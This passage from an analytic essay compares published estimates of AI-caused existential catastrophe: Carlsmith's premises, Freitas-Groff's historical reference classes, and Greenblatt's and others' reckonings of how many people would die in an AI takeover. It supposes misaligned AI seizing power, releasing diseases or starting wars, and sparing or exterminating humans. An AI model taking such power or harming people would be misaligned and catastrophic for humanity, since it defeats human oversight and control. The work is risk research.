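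Carlsmith discusses these problems in the report and, as a partial check, reformulates the argument with three premises, giving 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to disempowerment on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. He also lists the ways things could turn out fine instead of the ways they could go wrong, and gets a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Neither check is very strong, because he tried to keep his probabilities consistent and, as he admits, was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

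He also argues that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen for the conclusion to be true. One participant in the online discussion of the draft added that good forecasters often break questions into necessary steps. People tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and considering each step usually lowers their estimates.

The reviewers' answers provide a little evidence that estimating the overall probability directly gives a different result from multiplying the premises' probabilities. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall. The superforecasters' direct estimate was also higher than their product, though the use of medians may account for some of the difference. Most of the other reviewers' totals match their products closely, but they may have calculated one from the other.

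Another difficulty is that the conclusion can be true even if some premises are false. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. Carlsmith accepts that multiplying the premises' probabilities therefore gives a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. In the discussion he said he didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the risk, which would put the total at no more than roughly 10% on his original numbers.

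Rob Bensinger, who went on to survey AI safety researchers about the risk, thought 5% was too low. It implied 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which he considered as bold a prediction as 95% confidence that one would. He also argued that if AI was hard to forecast, the estimates published by people in the effective altruism community should have covered a wider range. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at 1% to 10%. Bensinger believed that most safety researchers at the leading organisations would have said more than 10%. He suspected that some people chose moderate numbers to avoid sounding like crackpots.

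Carlsmith took the charge of overconfidence seriously but said that 5% sometimes seemed too high to him. He had consulted specialists of the kind Bensinger meant, and his evidence about researchers' views did not quite fit Bensinger's account. He added that such researchers are a heavily selected group. He also thought that deliberately erring on the high side would be as misleading as erring on the low side. Another commenter disputed the symmetry between 5% and 95%, because most specific scenarios people imagine never happen. That seems right as a starting point, but it leaves open how far the arguments for this particular scenario should raise its probability.

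Carlsmith was closer to Bensinger on the width of the range than his headline figure suggests. He tried low and high values for each premise and got totals from about 1% to about 40%, though in the discussion he quoted the lower end as 0.1%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind.

### The revision to more than 10%

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate of existential catastrophe by 2070 to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total and does not update the 5.4% for disempowerment. Shorter timelines alone could not explain the increase, because his other original numbers would give 9.9% even if the timelines and incentives premises were both certain. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises, or given more weight to scenarios that the six premises don't cover. If he still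 gave the catastrophe premise about 95%, his probability of disempowerment would also have been above 10%.

In November 2025 Carlsmith joined the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. This seems to include disempowerment as well as extinction, since he also warned that Anthropic itself might well cause, or help cause, humanity's "extinction or full-scale disempowerment". He gave no deadline and, as in 2021, no separate probability for people surviving without power.

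## Zachary Freitas-Groff's priors from historical comparisons

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zachary Freitas-Groff looked for past events that resembled the arrival of superhuman AGI, whereas Christiano and Carlsmith reasoned mainly about how AI systems and their developers might behave. He asked how often these events had wiped out those already there and how much control the newcomers had gained. He estimated extinction and control separately, and his estimate for control was much higher.

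Open Philanthropy gave the document a second prize of $37,500 in a contest that drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise and does not want anyone to treat its numbers as definitive.

### How a reference class gives a prior

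A reference class is a set of past events similar to the one a forecaster wants to predict. A car insurer, for example, might use the accident records of drivers in the same city. The frequency of the outcome in that class gives a prior, a starting probability that the forecaster adjusts for how the new case differs.

Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. With a threshold of 10% of the population, the rate drops to 0.2% a year.

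This kind of counting does not work directly for human extinction, which has never happened, or for superhuman AGI, which had no precedent, so Freitas-Groff had to use stand-ins. He defends the approach by citing research showing that the best forecasters typically start with a base rate and then adjust it. He also thinks people judge very small probabilities badly and that comparisons can at least suggest the right order of magnitude.

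### The six classes and the results

Freitas-Groff used six reference classes. They are the arrival of newly intelligent species, other threats that people have said could end humanity (such as asteroids and engineered diseases), the power of governments and corporations, past inventions, AI systems so far, and defects in products such as cars and medicines. Some of them bear on only one of the two outcomes. These are his averages for the first fifty years of superhuman AI, with the arithmetic mean before the geometric mean:

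| Reference class | Human extinction | AI control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | 6.7% / 0.5% | 6.0% / 0.01% |
| Other extinction threats | 0.005% / 0.0004% | Not estimated |
| Governments and corporations | Not estimated | 20% / 29% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% / 2.8% | 14% / 9% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% / 0.14% | 30.5% / 56% |
| Product defects | 2.3% / 0.06% | Not estimated |
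| All classes, weighted | 3.75% / 0.03% | 15.7% / 25.8% |

In his summary, Freitas-Groff puts the prior for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% to 4%. For AI control over the resources humans now hold, the range is 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%. He expects existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to fall between the two.

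The means differ because an arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, depends mostly on the largest numbers, while a few tiny numbers can greatly lower a geometric mean. For 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean about 0.1%. A consistent comparison therefore uses the same kind of mean for both outcomes, either 4% for extinction and 16% for control, or 0.03% and 26%.

The 26% looks like a mistake. Freitas-Groff gives the species class the most weight, and its geometric mean for control is 0.01%. Weighting the four control classes equally would produce a geometric mean of about 5%, and giving species more weight would lower it. His geometric means for control over other periods are also far smaller, at 0.8% for the first ten years and 3.3% for the AI's whole lifetime. A misplaced decimal point would explain this, because 2.6% falls between those two figures. With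 that correction, the geometric mean for control would be about 80 times the one for extinction, instead of 800 times.

### Working through the species comparison

People who worry about AI often compare humanity's position to that of animals when humans appeared. Freitas-Groff tried to quantify this analogy. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans reached them. He treats the share of species lost as the chance that our species would go extinct after the arrival of something much more intelligent. If humans are the only relevant precedent, the prior is 50%.

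But other fairly intelligent animals have evolved without, as far as he knows, driving anything extinct. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, so he divides 50% by eight and gets 6.25%. Dividing by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. He then does the same with genera, the groups into which biologists sort species. Humans' arrival preceded the loss of 67% of megafauna genera, and dividing that by the four genera of great ape gives 17%, or about 1 in 6, which is the top of his summary range for extinction.

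The same prehistoric extinctions can support a prior of 0.11% or 67%, depending on whether a superhuman AI is more like an average primate or a human. Freitas-Groff sees a case for the lower prior because humans may be an outlier among intelligent species, and for the higher one because an AI more intelligent than humans might also be more dangerous than humans were.

He then has to decide how fast an AI would act, since the megafauna disappeared over many thousands of years. If AI moved at the speed of a biological species, fifty years would be too short for it to cause such extinctions. He also considers measuring time by computation. Superhuman AI might perform as many computations in fifty years as all humans did in the millennia before the megafauna died out, and the full extinction rate would then apply. He gives weight to both approaches and adds other comparisons, such as the effect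 of introduced mammals on island birds, to reach the 6.7% and 0.5% in the table.

Speed seems to have mattered for the megafauna too. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of megafauna disappeared, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff likens this to the worry that AI capabilities could jump too quickly for people to adapt.

### Why control comes out higher than extinction

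Freitas-Groff was surprised by how much higher his prior for AI taking control was than his prior for human extinction, and he offers three reasons for the gap. AI already looks set to do much of the work that people do. Humans and their organisations have captured a huge share of the world's resources. Technology has also transformed the world several times without causing human extinction.

The inventions class illustrates the third reason. Freitas-Groff listed inventions that an observer at the time might have feared would end humanity, and grouped them into categories. His starting prior treats very high and very low risks as equally plausible. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives the next one a 1/(2*n* + 2) chance of causing extinction. With ten categories, that is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. The chance that the next one transforms the world is (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1),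 where *k* is the number of earlier inventions that did so. Each of these, such as writing or industrial machinery, raises the estimate for transformation, while the count of extinctions stays at zero.

The absence of past human extinctions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe one. Freitas-Groff acknowledges this problem for natural risks such as asteroids, but thinks it affects estimates for recent, man-made threats less.

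Freitas-Groff trusts the species class most, and it is one of the few that covers both outcomes. It reverses the overall pattern, with estimates for extinction slightly higher than those for control on the arithmetic mean and much higher on the geometric mean. Part of the overall gap therefore comes from which comparisons he was able to make. Governments and corporations raise only the control estimate, while asteroids and engineered diseases lower only the extinction estimate.

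Human history contains many cases of groups that lost power and survived. James Miller's essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects some of them, including the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, the British colonisation of Australia and the East India Company's rise to power in India. These cases show that a small group with better organisation or technology can take over a much larger society, often killing a great many people but not everyone. (Ryan Greenblatt later used human coups and wars as a guide to how many people might die in an AI takeover.) But Miller chose these conquests because they succeeded. To estimate how often such encounters end in takeover, one would also need to count the invasions that failed and the encounters that ended in trade or stalemate. Some of the groups also regained power, as India did when it became independent in 1947.

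Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of indigenous cultures as evidence about extinction, and found a projection that 90% of minority languages would die out. He left such figures out because they mostly reflect people surviving but being absorbed into larger societies. However, a people's absorption on someone else's terms is one of the closest historical parallels to disempowerment without extinction.

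A commenter suggested another class, the human species that were alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff had looked into it and thought perhaps one of the roughly 18 species, the Neanderthals, had died out because of us, which would be about 6%. He considered the evidence too unclear to include, partly because some of these species interbred with ours and climate change may have caused most of the extinctions.

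### What "control" measures

The extinction figures are probabilities, but most of the control figures are shares. An expected share of 16% could mean a 16% chance that AI controls everything and an 84% chance that it controls nothing. It could also mean that AI is certain to control 16% of resources and people keep the rest, which would not be disempowerment. Among the control figures, only the one from the inventions class is a probability, and it is the probability that an invention transforms the world, whoever ends up in charge.

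If permanent disempowerment requires AI to hold nearly all resources, its probability cannot be much higher than AI's expected share of them. This supports Freitas-Groff's use of control as an upper limit on existential risk. But if AI could disempower humanity with only half of all resources, an expected share of 16% would allow a probability of up to 32%.

The measures also differ in how well they capture power. The government and corporate figures include public spending as a share of the US economy and corporate assets as a share of all assets. People run these organisations and can sometimes vote out or replace those in charge. Freitas-Groff admits that it is hard to separate an organisation's resources from its members' resources. The AI figures extrapolate how much work machines could automate. A factory owner who automates every job may have more power than before, even if the workers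 have less.

Measuring resources probably understates how much power other species have lost. Humans use about half the world's land by one of the estimates he cites, but gorillas and chimpanzees living on the other half have no more control over its future than those whose forests people have already cleared.

Asked about this in the comments on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff said the 5% to 60% range measures how much of the value of humanity's future will depend on what AI systems do. That leaves room for human autonomy, since people might decide what the systems do. He guessed in "rough, nebulous terms" that AI would erode human autonomy over 10% of our future, a sort of midpoint between his results for extinction and control. This guess is closer to an estimate of disempowerment than the main results are, but it is still a share of the future, and he doesn't say the loss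 would be permanent.

Subtracting one range from the other does not give the probability of disempowerment with survivors. Based on the arithmetic means, existential risk could lie anywhere from 4%, if every catastrophe caused extinction, to 16%, if futures with survivors added 12 percentage points. In his one direct comparison, Freitas-Groff writes that a world where force or manipulation keeps humans confined to Earth could be ten times as likely as extinction. If that ratio applied to all disempowerment without extinction, about 90% of the risk would come from futures with survivors, compared with roughly half of Christiano's takeover risk. But ten times his 4% mean for extinction is 40%, well above his means for control, and he expects existential risk to be lower than those. The ratio fits his lower estimates of extinction better, and he gives no calculation for it.

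### Can history say anything about this?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected to this style of argument years earlier. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* he accepts that a student who has always finished homework a day before the deadline will probably do so again, whatever the student's plans. The method works there because the earlier assignments resemble the next one as closely as they resemble each other. For self-improving AI, he thinks people can choose the origin of life, the invention of agriculture or failed prophecies of the apocalypse as the comparison, and so get whatever answer they already favoured. He calls this "reference class tennis".

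Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that a spread of estimates shows which comparisons someone must rely on to reach a given answer, which seems to be the exercise's most useful result. To reach an extinction probability of 50% or more, someone must treat AI as the equivalent of prehistoric humans among the megafauna, because none of his other classes gives a main estimate that high. Several comparisons can give figures far below 1%, including asteroids, the average primate and the AI systems built so far. Freitas-Groff thinks the figures for asteroids and similar threats are probably too low for AI, because a system that pursues goals is more likely to kill everyone than an accident is.

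The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the approach more completely. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class. Insurers' estimates of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose, which is tolerable. But Narayanan and Kapoor see the central uncertainties about AI as whether people can build superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it, and past extinctions and industrial revolutions provide no evidence about either.

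Freitas-Groff's numbers don't account for the first of those uncertainties. He labels his summary estimates "by 2070", but the underlying figures cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives. They therefore assume that it arrives, and they extend past 2070 for any system built after 2020. The species comparison has some bearing on the second uncertainty, because the usual arguments that AI would seek resources and protect itself should also apply to intelligent animals. It is weak evidence, though, because people design and train AI to serve them, and mammoths had no such influence over the first humans.

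Freitas-Groff's final probabilities for all of these outcomes were higher than the historical comparisons suggested, but the exercise led him to think that extinction was less likely, and AI more important overall, than he had thought before.

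## Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how many people would die in a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about 50% of the people then living would die, on average across all the ways a takeover could go. He puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25%, which leaves about a 75% chance that at least some humans survive. Carlsmith did not make a similar estimate of how likely everyone would be to die if AI disempowered humanity.

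Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He wrote them because he expected many more deaths than someone else did. They appeared in September 2025, during the debate over Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greenblatt was one of the more optimistic participants in that debate.

### Who counts as dead

Greenblatt defines a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all the power held by civilisation on Earth, while acting egregiously against their developers' intentions and without any other group of humans controlling them. His definition excludes futures in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of power. It also excludes AIs that gain their power by paying or trading with people and mostly keep their side of the deals. Carlsmith's 5.4% includes power gained through such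 deals, so multiplying it by Greenblatt's 25% would combine figures for two different events.

His definition of death also includes altering people without their informed consent, if they would consider the change as bad as dying or if it turns them into someone extremely different. An AI that rewired everybody's brain to approve of it would therefore count as having killed everybody, even though their bodies were still alive. Uploading a person (scanning their brain and running it as software) counts as death if they would object on reflection, but not if they agreed or would be fine with it.

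Extinction means that the takeover causes every human in the universe to be dead, in this sense, within 300 years. It doesn't count as extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or become something inhuman. The 300-year limit includes most of the slow deaths that Christiano's ten-year window could leave out.

These definitions affect how much of the estimate is about survival without power. Most definitions would treat people with rewired brains as an extreme case of disempowered survivors, but Greenblatt counts them as dead. If humanity had chosen to live as software, he would count it as alive. He also notes that survivors could suffer fates as bad as death or worse.

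### Why it would be cheap to keep people alive

Greenblatt agrees with the pessimists that if AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. The AIs would build factories, power plants and spacecraft very quickly, and might boil the oceans with waste heat or dismantle the biosphere for energy and materials.

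Greenblatt says the AIs could avoid this by building shelters and moving people into them before the environment became unliveable. In discussion after the notes came out, he suggested that they could expand at full speed until they had the industrial capacity for shelters, then pause only long enough to round people up. He thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

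An AI expanding into the rest of the universe would lose resources by delaying, because space is expanding and galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach. But the universe is so large and long-lived that Greenblatt puts the loss from such a short delay at well under one billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control. Keeping the Earth liveable would take more resources than building shelters, though probably still less than a billionth of the total. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

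The AIs would therefore need only a tiny reason to spare people. They might care about humans slightly, perhaps because of something they picked up in training. Or someone else might reward them for sparing humans, such as aliens they could one day meet who want humans to be alive. Greenblatt also includes *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. When asked, he guessed that 60% of his optimism came from trade and 40% from the AI's own preferences.

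People spared for these reasons might still fare badly. An AI with only a weak motive to keep humans alive could destroy the biosphere and leave humanity in a shelter, or scan everyone and store them on a computer.

### When a little concern isn't enough

Greenblatt gives three conditions under which AIs with a slight concern for humans would kill most of them anyway.

An AI might be impatient. If waiting a month meant losing more than a millionth of what it valued, a very small concern for humans would not be enough to make it wait. Greenblatt thinks most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, since an impatient AI would value the delayed benefits of a takeover less and be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

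Several AIs might also be racing one another to claim the Solar System. An AI that already owned everything would lose almost nothing by delaying a month to save people. But if rival AIs couldn't agree to slow down together, any one of them that delayed might lose a large part of its share.

Finally, the AI might never get round to it. People and organisations are very bad at acting on small priorities that take few resources and have nothing to do with their main work. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better, and that such a failure is plausible but unlikely.

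### From the argument to the numbers

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that one of these conditions makes that motive insufficient. The chance that the motive exists and is sufficient is therefore 85% times 80%, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then adjusts slightly for two other possibilities. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care a lot, which he defines as more than one part in a thousand, and this would usually be enough even where a small motive was not. Some AIs might also have no interest in rapid expansion. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

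Expansion kills about 30% of people on average across all outcomes. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of this, futures in which most but not all people die account for about 7, and futures with a smaller death toll account for about another 7.

The AIs might also want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI could end up with strange goals that concern humans in particular. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of people now living. He gives this cause an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of extinction.

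The remaining deaths come from the takeover itself. An AI might release a disease to weaken resistance, or kill most people afterwards because its hold on power was not yet secure. Failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people, because they would have more trouble winning without mass killing. On the other hand, an AI might need human allies for a while. He guesses that the takeover kills about 25% of people in expectation and has a 5% chance of causing extinction. Both figures assume that industrial expansion has not already done so.

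| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% | Not given |
| The takeover itself | Not given | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | Not given | 25% | 50% |

The extinction figures add up to 24%. If the causes are independent, the combined probability is 22.5%. Greenblatt rounds to 25%.

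He calculates expected deaths by adding the 25% chance that everyone dies to the deaths in the other 75% of cases, where he thinks about 35% of people die on average. Those cases add 26 points (0.75 × 35%), for a total of about 51%. He doesn't show how he got the 35%, but it is consistent with his other numbers, which give an average of 36% if the causes are independent and "many people" means about 70% of humanity.

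So although three-quarters of his takeovers leave survivors, the average death toll in those cases is close to three billion.

Half of the expected deaths in his estimate thus come from futures in which humanity survives. The 50% is an average over very different outcomes, so it is not a forecast that half of humanity dies.

### What human coups and wars suggest

The figure for deaths in the takeover itself is the least developed of the three, and readers of the notes questioned Greenblatt about it. He had been moderately persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which typically kill a small fraction of a country's population. Plotters often do best by keeping a coup bloodless.

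One reader replied that plotters spare people because they want a population to rule, and an AI with robots would not need one. The reader added that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would also have to worry about missile strikes, sabotage and rival AIs, and that a lethal virus would remove all of these dangers at once. Greenblatt answered that mass killing is also risky for the AI, since it could provoke a much stronger response while people were still able to mount one. He said an AI steadily gaining power might do better to wait, and might have nothing to gain from killing everyone by the time it could do so safely.

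Another reader suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war and rebuild with the robots that survived. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

His answers make it seem less certain that a takeover would kill everyone, but they depend on how strong the AI is when it acts. Past coups are weak evidence here because they all needed living people to carry them out and to run the country afterwards.

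### Christiano's earlier version

Christiano had made much the same argument in a 2023 reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* He wrote that the chance of a takeover killing billions was more like 50% than 99%. He put the AI's gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in. He saw no good reason to be confident that AI systems would lack any comparable concern for the civilisation that made them. He could imagine arguments that lowered the chance that they would care to 50%, but not to 10%.

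Christiano thought war between AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' head start would make little difference to the AIs as a group, but it could decide which of them won. He also worried about weak AIs that had to make threats or kill people to win, and about AIs with inconvenient goals, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He considered all of these more likely than an AI that killed people because it didn't care about them at all.

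Greenblatt holds his estimates loosely, as his numbers in the same discussion show. He first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone if it did, which implies a 33% chance of extinction. He later cut the 50% to about 20%. His 2025 figure for extinction is slightly above that 20%, although extinction should be less likely than the death of more than 99% of people. Different definitions may explain part of this. In the older estimate, he did not count cases where an AI let people live out normal lives and then allowed civilisation to end, but these seem to qualify as extinction in the newer one.

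### Soares and Yudkowsky on indifference

Soares describes an AI that is completely indifferent to humanity. He argues that such an AI would burn the biosphere for energy even if it could mine asteroids, because it could do both. If it enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people in particular, because a species that has built one superintelligence could build another. A commenter replied to this last point that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

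Greenblatt also expects indifferent AIs to kill everyone, but he and Soares disagree about how likely indifference is. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

The small amount of energy needed to spare the Earth would not give an AI a reason to do so either. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a gap in a shell of solar collectors so that sunlight could reach the Earth would use about 0.000000045% of the AI's energy. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. This refutes the claim Yudkowsky was targeting, that superintelligent AI would leave the Earth alone merely because space is big. It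 doesn't refute Greenblatt's argument, because he separately estimates that the AI will have some reason to give up the energy.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against that estimate. *Resources for Chapter 5* states that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount, and *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that slight concern would probably not help much if it did exist. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that preferences interfere with one another. In their view, an AI that liked having humans around would probably want to edit them, just as people who love nature might still want to edit out parasites that eat animals alive.

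They also list ways in which an AI could give people what they want and ruin them. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They say that caring about humans in a way that humans would welcome is a "small, narrow target".

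Greenblatt would count several of these futures as extinction or mass death, especially those in which the AI edits people or uploads them against their will. But in others, humans go on living for a very long time under arrangements they can't change, which is permanent disempowerment without extinction. The examples therefore better support the claim that survivors might be miserable than the claim that there would be none. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, and they don't offer these futures as forecasts. They compare the book's title to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison, which is a fair warning even if a doctor might conceivably save the friend.

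Soares has been less certain in conversation. In an exchange with Christiano about whether AI would be kind, he said he was not sure he would put more than 90% on people ending up dead. Christiano's arguments moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them. When Greenblatt's notes appeared, Soares welcomed what he saw as their agreement that a rogue superintelligence would ruin the future and at best leave people as something like zoo animals. He thought Greenblatt's probabilities for trade with aliens were too high, and that in most versions of that scenario people would experience something they would call death before any aliens revived them.

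### Which premise divides them

One reader of the Redwood Research notes accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument but changed one number. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, while the reader gave at most 10% to 15%. The reader assigned 1% to preferences acquired in training, 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches of history who had succeeded at alignment, and 5% to 10% to trade with aliens. The figure for training is so low because developers who could make an AI care about humans in the right way would probably also have prevented the takeover.

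That change alone makes extinction very likely instead of unlikely, even with the same assumptions about how many resources it takes to keep humans alive, how AIs might race and how many people the takeover itself kills. If AI has a 15% chance of caring slightly, then in the other 85% of cases nothing restrains the industrial expansion and, by Greenblatt's reasoning, practically everyone dies. His 15% estimate for extinction through expansion also happens to equal the 15% chance he gives to AIs having no motive to spare humans.

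His 85% depends a good deal on aliens or acausal trade, which both involve beings that nobody has observed. In the later discussion, he put the chance that AI itself would be kind enough to spare humanity at roughly 50%. A reader who accepts that figure but gives no weight to aliens or acausal trade would estimate at least a 50% chance of extinction from industrial expansion, and about 54% after adding the other two causes.

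Another reader disputed what "caring slightly" means, objecting that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, saving the Earth might require an AI to give up only one galaxy out of billions, but an AI that liked humans a little might like a galaxy's worth of something else more. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much one could do with that billionth. He thought most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour existing humans.

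The evidence on either side is thin. Humans are the only example of a powerful intelligent species, and they look after weaker animals a little. A billionth of the world's yearly output is about $100,000, and people spend more than that on monkeys, though they have destroyed most of the monkeys' habitat. AI systems learn from human writing and developers reward them for behaving kindly, which Christiano took as a reason to expect some kindness to persist. Soares replied that kindness could take so many forms that an AI's version would probably not be one that people could live with. Neither argument seems strong enough to justify a probability near 0% or 100%, which weakens the case for near-certain extinction more than it weakens Greenblatt's estimate.

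### Levin's two-peaked estimate

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI progress, disagreed with Greenblatt about the middle of the range because he expects either relatively few deaths or almost complete extermination. He argued that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so the AI would either lose or have a strong reason to exterminate them. Defences such as armies, hospitals and power grids also tend to keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He compared this to airline accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50% of the passengers.

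Levin also doubted that a rogue AI would weigh gains and losses as rationally as Greenblatt's argument requires. He wrote that when current systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a confused or malicious persona, and that a superintelligence in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

Greenblatt gave a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He said this came to about 89% expected deaths given takeover. The figures are consistent if the 63% consists entirely of futures without a takeover, which leaves a 37% chance of takeover. If half of people die on average in the 8% case, expected deaths given takeover are (29 + 4) / 37, or about 89%.

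On that reading, Levin's peak with few deaths mostly represents worlds in which people keep control, and he gives almost no weight to a takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive. He disagrees with Greenblatt more about this than about intermediate death tolls. Levin's 29% can't be divided between extinction and survival without power, because he counted the humans in the zoo among the dead. At most 78% of his takeovers (29 out of 37) end in extinction, and the share could be much lower.

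Levin has a good objection to the idea of passive, incidental mass death, since Greenblatt says little in his notes about how people would respond. But Levin assumes a single impact in his airline comparison. A takeover could include a war in one region, a famine in another and an AI that stopped killing once resistance ended. Human wars and epidemics have often killed a large minority of a population.

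### Combining the estimate with a probability of takeover

Greenblatt's figures need a separate probability of takeover before they say anything about the overall risk. His colleague Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, supplied one in 2026. He put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's notes on what would follow. The calculation is short:

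- Takeover followed by extinction: 35% × 25% = 8.75%, or about 9%.
- Takeover with some human survivors: 35% × 75% = 26.25%, or about 26%.

The non-extinction share is 75%, so someone with these views should think humanity is about three times as likely to survive without power as to go extinct. The ten-year limit applies only to the takeover. Extinction could follow at any time in the next 300 years, so the 9% is not a forecast of extinction within a decade.

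With Levin's upper limit of 78% for extinction given takeover, the same 35% splits into a 27% chance of extinction and an 8% chance that people survive without power. With the sceptical reader's 85%, it splits into 30% and 5%. The total risk of takeover is the same in all three combinations, but the chance that people survive without power varies fivefold.

### Does the split matter?

Greenblatt writes that, on typical worldviews, it shouldn't much affect a person's actions whether a takeover kills 25% of people in expectation or 90%, or whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%. In every case, humanity would lose control of its future and probably most of that future's potential value. Levin agrees that the question has little effect on what to do, and Soares regards the more exotic kinds of survival as a tangent.

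This works best for people who care mainly about the very long run. A participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The participant argued that telling them everyone will almost certainly die is misleading if the speaker is mainly concerned about the galaxies and the chance of death is closer to even. The participant compared it to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replied that he did expect people to die, and that most people would care about different things if they thought it over.

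The split could also affect some practical choices. Greenblatt notes that measures that fail to prevent an eventual takeover might still reduce deaths from earlier failed attempts. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today could reasonably put more effort into defences against engineered pandemics than someone who cares mostly about who ends up in charge.

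## Gradual disempowerment: losing control without a takeover

Carlsmith and Greenblatt both estimated what might happen if AI systems took power that nobody meant to give them. In a January 2025 paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to take control. They presented a version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They did not estimate how likely this loss of control is. Two of them have since given figures, but these also cover faster disasters.

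### How people could lose control

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and culture serve people partly because they depend on people. AI would also weaken the deliberate ways people exert control, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Votes and purchases have less influence when people earn little and officials depend on machines for assessments of what is possible.

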